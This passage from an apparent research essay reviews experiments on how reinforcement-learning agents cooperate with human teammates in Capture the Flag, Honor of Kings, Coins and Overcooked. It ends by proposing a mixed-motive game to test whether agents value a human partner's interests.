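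Perceived warmth predicted preferences in all three studies. In the third, a one-unit increase in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing the agent again, that would raise the chance to about 68%. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, perceived warmth and competence together reached 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the participant's score. Both perceptions still improved the prediction when the researchers also included the score.

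People also tended to prefer the partner with whom they scored more. In the first study, each extra point that a person earned with one partner rather than another multiplied the odds of preferring that partner by 1.12, so a ten-point lead would roughly triple the odds. People's impressions of a partner's intentions gave the researchers information about these preferences that the score did not.

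In the first two studies, people tended to like a partner less the more competent it seemed, once its warmth was taken into account. In the third, competence made no significant difference to whether they stayed. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and leave the reason open. A likely reason is that a skilled selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a clumsy one, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent.

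That explanation wouldn't apply to teammates in Capture the Flag, because they receive the same payoff. The findings on warmth are also less directly relevant, since an FTW agent couldn't show selfish intentions by taking its partner's coins. A person might still see the agent as cold, for example after being shot in the back. To find out whether such impressions affected the tournament ratings, DeepMind would have had to ask about a teammate's intentions and ability separately.

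### Agents that helped people with their own goals

The later experiments closest to DeepMind's tournament used Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game in which each team tries to destroy a crystal in the other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) put one person on a team with four agents. They compared Wukong, an agent trained in all-agent teams to win, with a version they had retrained to help its human teammate.

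They began by asking 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. A high personal performance score got more votes than winning. The other most popular answers were taking part in fights, having impressive moments and collecting resources.

The simplest way to train a helpful agent is to reward it whenever its human teammate achieves one of these goals. In outline, training then maximises

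$$\mathbb{E}\left[G+\alpha\,G^H\right]$$

where $G$ is the agent's usual discounted reward, $G^H$ is the discounted reward for the human's goals, and $\alpha$ sets how much the human's goals count. This gives an agent credit for things that the person would have achieved anyway. An agent trained in this way followed its teammate around for the whole match, and the team's win rate fell sharply.

Gao and colleagues solved the problem by first estimating how well the person would do with the original agent. They then trained the new agent on the difference:

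$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[G^H\mid s,a\right]-V_H(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the agent's action, and $V_H(s)$ is what the person is expected to achieve with the original agent. If a player would normally earn 3 points of human reward from a position and can expect 5 after the agent acts, the gain is 2. If the player can still expect only 3, the gain is zero. The agent learned to help in ways that increased the player's expected reward, such as leaving a resource for its teammate to collect.

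During this training, the agents played with a program that imitated human play. The researchers then tested them with the 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each player played 20 matches without knowing which kind of agent was on the team. The researchers also slowed the agents' responses to bring them closer to skilled human play.

| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: retrained | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: retrained |
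|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Reasonable behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players liked the retrained agents much more, even though they won slightly less often with them. The lower win rates could be due to chance. If the matches were split evenly, as the percentages suggest, each win rate is based on about 150 matches, and the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But winning can't explain the better ratings. If a win added one point to a rating, as in the illustration for Capture the Flag, the lower win rates would have reduced the ratings by about 0.05. Overall preference rose by 1.13 points among the stronger players and 1.30 among the others.

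People may, however, have been responding to their own success. Their individual performance scores rose with the retrained agents, from 8.86 to 10.28 in the stronger group and from 7.44 to 9.10 in the weaker one. An FTW agent that captured most of the flags could have lowered its partner's score.

Wukong was trained to win, so it resembles the FTW agents more than the retrained version does. Its ratings were much less favorable than DeepMind's result would suggest. On the scales for gaming experience and overall preference, the researchers described a 3 as "close to teaming up with human teammates". The stronger players rated Wukong at almost exactly 3, and the others rated it lower. One participant said that Wukong teammates "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

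Several things could explain the difference from DeepMind's result. The players were comparing Wukong with human teammates they remembered, who could presumably talk to them, rather than with silent strangers in the same experiment. A person is also easier to leave out on a team with four agents than on a team of two. The instructions may also have lowered Wukong's ratings, because Gao and colleagues told all the players that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, but had trained only the new version to do so.

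The experiment doesn't show whether people would enjoy being followed. The agent that stayed beside its teammate all match resembles the FTW agents halfway through training, when they also followed teammates a lot. Gao and colleagues didn't test it with people because it won so rarely. The more successful retrained agent also followed its teammate more than Wukong did, so staying nearby could explain some of its popularity.

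### Agents that could exchange commands with people

An earlier Honor of Kings experiment, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023), let people and agents send each other short commands that combined a place with an action, such as coming to kill a dragon. An agent that received several commands estimated which was most valuable and tried to carry it out within 20 seconds.

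The researchers again recruited 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. When one person played with four agents, communication raised the team's win rate from 42% to 54% for the stronger players and from 23% to 37% for the others. Agents that chose at random which commands to follow did worse than agents that didn't communicate, with win rates of 28% for the stronger players and 5% for the others.

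People also gave the communicating agents the highest overall ratings, but these agents won more often too, so it's unclear from the ratings how much people valued the communication itself. How often players followed commands is more informative. Strong players followed 78.5% of the communicating agents' commands, about the same as for one another's (74.9%), but only 35.7% of the random agents', so they could evidently tell sensible requests from bad ones.

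DeepMind's tournament allowed no communication, so an FTW agent's partner never saw it fail to understand a request. If players had been able to give orders, agents not trained to follow them might have seemed much less collaborative.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested how much it matters whether people believe their partner is a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. About half played with a person and half with a bot. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

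The experiment separated the effect of what the partner did from the effect of what people believed about it. Counting everyone, regardless of what the researchers had told them, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with human partners. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the advantage bots had when people thought the bots were human.

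The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a partner labelled a bot, even when the partner had made the same moves, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told a further 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice had almost no effect.

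The experiment measured how people acted and didn't ask them to rate their partners. But it suggests that a player could judge two teammates differently for doing the same thing if one is known to be a machine. Because DeepMind hid its agents' identities, its result may not hold when people know which teammates are agents. Knowing this might matter less in Capture the Flag, because a player can't gain by letting a teammate down. But someone who doubts that a machine will guard the base might stay behind to guard it, then blame the agent when the team fails to score.

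The participants in the 2024 Honor of Kings experiment knew that all their teammates were machines, but they still rated the retrained agents well above the level associated with people on the rating scale. Any prejudice against machines was evidently too weak to prevent high ratings for a helpful partner. It could still have lowered the ratings, but Gao and colleagues could not check this because they had no group that believed its teammates were human.

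### What this means for the Capture the Flag ratings

These experiments weaken the idea that people simply like whichever teammate brings better results. The idea could still hold for the FTW agents, because their effect on results was probably much larger, at about 35 percentage points in the earlier illustration. The two kinds of agent in the 2024 Honor of Kings experiment differed by about five percentage points, and the two in the 2021 Hanabi experiment had no detectable difference in score. Other qualities can outweigh a small difference in success but might not outweigh one of 35 points.

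Individual skill also seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because people found much of Wukong's behaviour unreasonable even though it was a very strong player. In a two-player team, however, a skilled agent may help its partner more and be easier to notice, so the FTW agents could have earned more admiration for the same ability.

Experiments with Hanabi give some support to the idea that steadily pursuing an obvious goal made the agents appealing teammates. People disliked a Hanabi partner they couldn't understand, and they minded plainly irrational moves. An FTW agent heading for a flag is easy to understand, and players didn't need to learn a code to work with it. That could have given it an advantage over a human teammate who was lost in the maze, though this is only a plausible guess.

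The Honor of Kings results make it more plausible that people notice and value complementary play, because players gave higher ratings to agents that helped at the right moment and left resources to them. But the retrained agents learned to do this from rewards based on a human teammate's goals, and the FTW agents never had such rewards.

The experiments with Coins and Honor of Kings, and Siu and colleagues' two Hanabi studies, all compared AI partners with other AI partners. They can show which qualities people like in an agent, but they can't confirm or contradict DeepMind's claim that players rated its agents above human teammates. A player could find an FTW agent less considerate than one trained to help and still rate it above a human stranger who doesn't talk.

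## Whether cooperation learned among agents extends to humans

The FTW agents learned to cooperate with one another, and DeepMind then gave them human teammates. To claim that their cooperation extends to humans could mean any of three things:

- An agent plays well beside a person it has never met.
- It adapts to that person's habits and aims.
- It gives weight to the person's interests even when this costs it reward.

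Suppose Ana has an agent as her teammate. They may play well together just because the agent has habits that suit most partners. If the agent attacks more after seeing that she prefers to defend, it is adapting to her. Now suppose Ana earns money for every flag she carries home herself. If the agent leaves flags for her when it would earn more reward by taking them, it is giving weight to her interests.

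The tournament provides some evidence that the agents could play well with strangers, since teams of one human and one agent occasionally beat teams of two agents, although the agent's individual skill could explain that. There is hardly any evidence about adaptation, because most of the published behaviour records come from matches among agents, and none about conflicting interests, because teammates shared every result.

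Teammates who win or lose together can still want different things. A human player may want to practise defending or score the last capture, but the agents' rewards gave them no reason to learn about such wishes.

### Teammates, opponents and out-groups

Although the agents trained only with one another, their rewards gave them no reason to treat people as an out-group, a group excluded from their cooperation. The 13 events in the reward table distinguish between the agent, its teammate and its opponents, but not between programs and people. A flag capture by a human teammate therefore has the same value in the agent's table as one by an agent teammate, and a capture by a human opponent carries the same penalty as any other opponent's.

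The agents had no opportunity to learn loyalty to other agents, because teams changed from match to match and going easy on a former partner would only have lost them matches. No people took part in training, so the learning algorithm could neither reward nor discourage treating people differently.

The agent helps a human player only while her captures count for its own team. If it covers her route home in one match and the draw puts her on the other team in the next, it will tag her. This behaviour shows neither goodwill nor hostility towards her, since either would persist after a change of teams.

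The agents could still be worse teammates to people than to each other, because habits that suit a fast, familiar partner may not suit a slow one. If an agent were equally unhelpful to a program that moved like a person, the cause would probably be the unfamiliar style of play rather than the fact that a partner is human.

### Why mistakes matter more in a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, doubted that success in Capture the Flag shows that agents can coordinate with people, because that success may come from the agents' individual ability. They also pointed out that an agent can benefit from a human opponent's mistakes but not from a human partner's.

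They illustrated this with two small games in which an agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the agent's score low, so the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the two share a score, and the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person replies correctly. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

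The same difference holds more generally. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's average score when it follows policy $\pi$ and the person follows policy $\sigma$. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent can choose the policy $\pi^*$ with the best worst case. Then

$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma'}u(\pi,\sigma')\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

so no opponent, however strange, can push the agent below that guaranteed score. In a common-payoff game, the best that joint training can find is a pair of policies, $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$, that together score as much as possible. Then

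$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \le\ u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

A partner who departs from $\sigma^*$ can leave the score unchanged or lower it, and nothing in the training limits how far it falls.

In Capture the Flag, an agent can play both with and against humans. A human teammate's unexpected choices may lose the team flags, but human opponents' mistakes can offset some of that loss. The match result shows only the net effect, so a team that coordinates badly can still score well.

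### Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiment

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked to make coordination harder to avoid. Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid, with no opponents. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both players then receive 20 points.

The researchers used five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, players walk around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can cook and serve, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, each player can do the whole job by walking around a long counter, but passing onions across it is faster. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a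 different job that they can do faster.

If two players in Coordination Ring pick a direction independently and at random, they block each other half the time. Two teammates who bump into each other in a Capture the Flag corridor lose a second or two, but in Coordination Ring neither player gets past until one gives way.

The researchers started with recordings of people playing in pairs and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split these games into two sets and trained a network on each to imitate the players. They used one network as a training partner for agents and the other in place of a human in tests.

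They then trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three, using the population-based method DeepMind had used for the FTW agents. A third set trained with the human imitation as a partner. In most kitchens, these agents started by playing with copies of themselves, which the imitation gradually replaced.

The self-play and population agents scored very highly when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the human stand-in, they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people, while the agents trained with the human imitation did much better. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same stand-in scored well above the self-play agents when paired with it.

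Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Overall, the agents trained with the human imitation scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). They scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining kitchens.

Those results leave out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. With these games included, the advantage over the population agents remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The second analysis also matters for judging how an agent copes with strangers, because they may test its limits too.

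The differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, the same agents kept colliding with a partner until the person gave way, whereas the agents trained with the human imitation could lead or follow. These observations are informal, but they illustrate how a team can score reasonably well when only the human adapts.

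### Training with beginners as well as experts

A population of three is a weak test of DeepMind's training method, which used 30 agents. Strouse and colleagues tested a population of 32 agents that trained together. This was closer to how the FTW agents trained, although it lacked their matchmaking and evolving rewards. They compared it with self-play, training on an imitation of human play, and a new method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP).

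FCP trains agents in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they could settle on different habits. They saved three copies of each agent: one before training, one when it earned about half its final reward, and one at the end. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from beginners to experts.

In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them. Its policy $\pi$ should maximise

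$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\pi,\sigma_i)\big]$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the policy of partner $i$. Because the partners no longer learn, they can't adjust to the new agent's habits, so the agent has to do all the adjusting. The FTW agents' partners were learning at the same time as they were, and matchmaking favoured partners of similar skill.

FCP agents needed to train with beginners as well as finished experts. With a program that imitated human play, they delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with the experts. With a partner that had learned nothing, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of original agents from four to 32 raised deliveries with the human imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 64 or 128 made little further difference.

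The researchers then recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each with several kinds of agent, and paid them a bonus of 10 cents per soup. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three alternatives (p < 0.001 for each), even though FCP uses no human data.

People also preferred FCP agents to all the others, although the evidence for this is weaker. The preference over agents trained with a model that imitates humans was barely significant (p = 0.047), and participants sometimes favoured another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

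Another comparison is more relevant to Capture the Flag because it includes joint training in a population, the method closest to DeepMind's. People delivered about as many soups with agents trained this way as with agents trained on a human imitation, but they clearly preferred the latter (p = 0.003).

People stood still much more than agents do, which may explain part of the trouble. Self-play and jointly trained agents had seldom encountered such partners, while FCP agents had trained with beginners. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

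FCP agents also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. This made FCP agents easier to work with, but it doesn't prove that they adapted to individuals, because an agent with a fixed habit of using both pots equally would also suit most people. Showing adaptation would require pairing the same agent with people who favour different pots and checking whether its choices changed.

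### One partner and many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that an imitation of a human might help mainly because its erratic play exposes the agent to more varied situations. They suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force even self-play agents to learn habits that people would share.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues started by testing this idea in a very simple game in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points by occupying different green squares. A self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails if the squares move.

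The Cross-Environment Cooperation method places the players and squares at random for every game, and the agent trains only with itself. The agent scored 0.931 on a normalised scale when playing with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

Training on new layouts prepares an agent for new partners, probably because a habit such as "red goes up" stops working when the squares move, so the agent needs a rule that fits every layout. Agents that train separately are more likely to arrive at the same general rule than at the same arbitrary habit.

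Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents on generated kitchens, then tested them on the five standard kitchens, which they had kept out of training, and on 100 new ones. FCP agents, each trained on a single kitchen, scored zero on all 100. So did agents trained by E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. The agents trained on generated kitchens could cooperate in the 100 new kitchens too.

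The study with people had 80 participants, half in the Coordination Ring kitchen and half in Counter Circuit. The new agents scored significantly higher with people than FCP agents did, even though FCP agents had trained on those kitchens. They scored lower than E3T, which had also trained on those kitchens. But people rated the new agents as the most adaptable, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often. After extra training on one kitchen, the new agents also received significantly higher overall ratings than E3T.

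Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people may score lower when those people have a poor plan, but this is only one possible explanation. The new agents were also less familiar with the kitchen than E3T was, and an agent can avoid collisions by keeping out of the way without supporting its partner's plan.

DeepMind trained the FTW agents with varied partners and a newly generated map for nearly every indoor match, so its tournament can't show which of the two prepared them to play with people. The cooking-game results suggest that the maps may have mattered at least as much as the 30 partners, but they don't show how much each contributed in Capture the Flag.

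### Measuring who relies on whom

Two players can score well and like playing together without relying on each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured reliance by looking for cases in which one player's action made the other's next step possible. For example, if Ben puts an onion on the counter and Ana picks it up, her action depends on his.

To define this precisely, they described each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Player $i$'s action depends on player $j$'s earlier action when

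$$\text{effects}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\text{preconditions}(a_i^{\,t+k}),\qquad i\ne j$$

They counted such a pair as constructive only if the object eventually contributed to the goal and the players weren't just passing it back and forth.

The researchers tested agents trained with FCP and three similar methods, COLE, MEP and HSP, all of which use a varied set of partners. They recruited 36 students, 31 of whom were in the final sample. The students played in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where it is necessary.

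The table shows averages for teams of one person and one agent. Handovers per soup are calculated from the published averages, assuming 20 points per soup, as in Carroll and colleagues' game.

| Agent | Points in Counter Circuit | Constructive handovers per soup there | Human attempts the agent ignored there | Constructive handovers per soup in Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 0.5 | 70% | 4.0 |
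| MEP | 50 | 0.4 | 82% | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41 | 0.7 | 81% | 4.0 |
| FCP | 23 | 0.9 | 98% | 4.0 |

In Counter Circuit, teammates could score highly without relying much on each other. Teams with COLE scored the most but made only one constructive handover for every two soups. Teams with FCP made more handovers per soup and scored far less. Across teams in this kitchen, score correlated only weakly with the number of constructive handovers (0.19).

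In Forced Coordination, the correlation was 0.81. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation when a task requires it. But the kitchen's layout makes a high correlation almost automatic. Each soup needs three onions and a dish, and all four have to cross the counter, so a team that delivers more soups must make more handovers. The last column of the table shows almost exactly four handovers per soup. The agents did cooperate, but the strong correlation is little evidence of whether they would choose to cooperate if they had an alternative.

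Capture the Flag is more like Counter Circuit, because one player can steal a flag and score without help. If the same pattern holds there, the results of a team of humans and agents are poor evidence of how much its members relied on each other.

The measure counts only objects that change hands, so it misses players who cooperate by using different pots or stepping aside for each other. It also counts an onion left on the counter as an attempt to cooperate, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. A test with a scripted partner avoided this second problem because the partner always put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. The agents still ignored 76% to 100% of them, and teams with FCP or HSP delivered no soup.

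This failure is surprising because FCP trains agents specifically to adjust to their partners. It probably happened because the training partners varied in skill but seldom in strategy. Two agents learning Counter Circuit by self-play can earn points sooner by working separately, because passing an onion is useless until the other player has learned to collect it. If few of the 96 partners passed onions, the new agent would have gained few points by learning to respond.

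As a possible remedy, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers to the usual one:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{handover}}$$

In preliminary training runs with FCP, MEP and HSP, constructive handovers increased while the task score stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but an agent that makes more handovers in training might still ignore a person who cooperates in some other way.

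A similar count would be possible in Capture the Flag. When Ben returns the Red flag and Ana then captures the Blue one, his action has made hers possible. The same is true when an opponent tags Ana, she drops the flag, and Ben carries it home. DeepMind could count such sequences in its match records and compare mixed teams with pairs of agents. The count would miss good guarding, which keeps the flag at the base, so DeepMind would also need to measure how the team divides attack and defence.

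### When helping a person costs the agent reward

None of the kitchen experiments can show whether an agent would give up anything for a person, because both players receive the same points for every soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. To test whether an agent would make such a sacrifice, researchers need a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

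Researchers could adapt fetch, the version of Capture the Flag with no opponents. Each player would score only for the flags they carried home. A locked gate would block each player's shortcut, and only the other player could open it, by standing on a switch. Opening the gate would let the partner collect $b$ more flags on average, while the helper would collect $c$ fewer because they would have less time.

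The researchers would train agents only with other agents, using the reward

$$r=\text{own flags}+\lambda\times\text{partner's flags}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a partner's flags count. With $\lambda=1$, the players share a payoff, as in the original fetch. With $\lambda=0$, the agent earns nothing from its partner's success. If the partner can't return the favour, helping increases the agent's reward only when

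$$\lambda b>c$$

For example, if opening the gate gives the partner four more flags and $\lambda=0.5$, it is worth doing as long as the agent gives up fewer than two flags.

The researchers would train one group of agents with $\lambda=0$ and another with $\lambda=0.5$, then stop the training and pair both groups with people and with unfamiliar agents. During these tests, they would vary how much an agent loses by helping, from half a flag to three flags. They would measure this loss by the standard used in training, because the agents would no longer be learning from rewards.

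Even an agent trained with $\lambda=0$ might open the gate because its partner may help it later. If the agent loses one flag by helping and has a chance $p$ of getting four flags' worth of help back, helping is worthwhile when $4p>1$, which means $p$ is above 25%. To remove this motive, the researchers should visibly disable the partner's switch in half the games, both in training and in the tests. If the agent stops helping in those games, it was helping to get help in return. They should also include games in which the partner's gate is already open, because an agent that still stands on the switch is following a habit.

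The agents trained with $\lambda=0.5$ would provide the main result. Suppose they stop helping other agents when helping would lose them two flags. If they stop at the same point with people, the weight they learned to give a partner's flags has carried over to humans. If they stop helping people when it would lose them one flag, people's interests count for only half as much in practice. Comparing people with a program that moves like a person could show whether the agents had simply failed to recognise when a slow, unfamiliar player needed help.

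Agents trained with $\lambda=0$ would probably not help anyone who couldn't help them in return, because reinforcement learning discourages actions that reduce an agent's total reward. The researchers would have to build in any greater concern for the partner, as McKee and colleagues did for two of their agents in Coins.

This test would measure whether an agent values its partner's flag count, but the partner may have a different goal. The researchers could therefore give some people another goal without telling the agent, for example by paying them only for blue flags. An agent that adapted to people and gave weight to their interests would notice which flags they went for and open the gate when it led to blue ones. An agent that had only learned to value its partner's flag count would open the gate just as readily for red ones.
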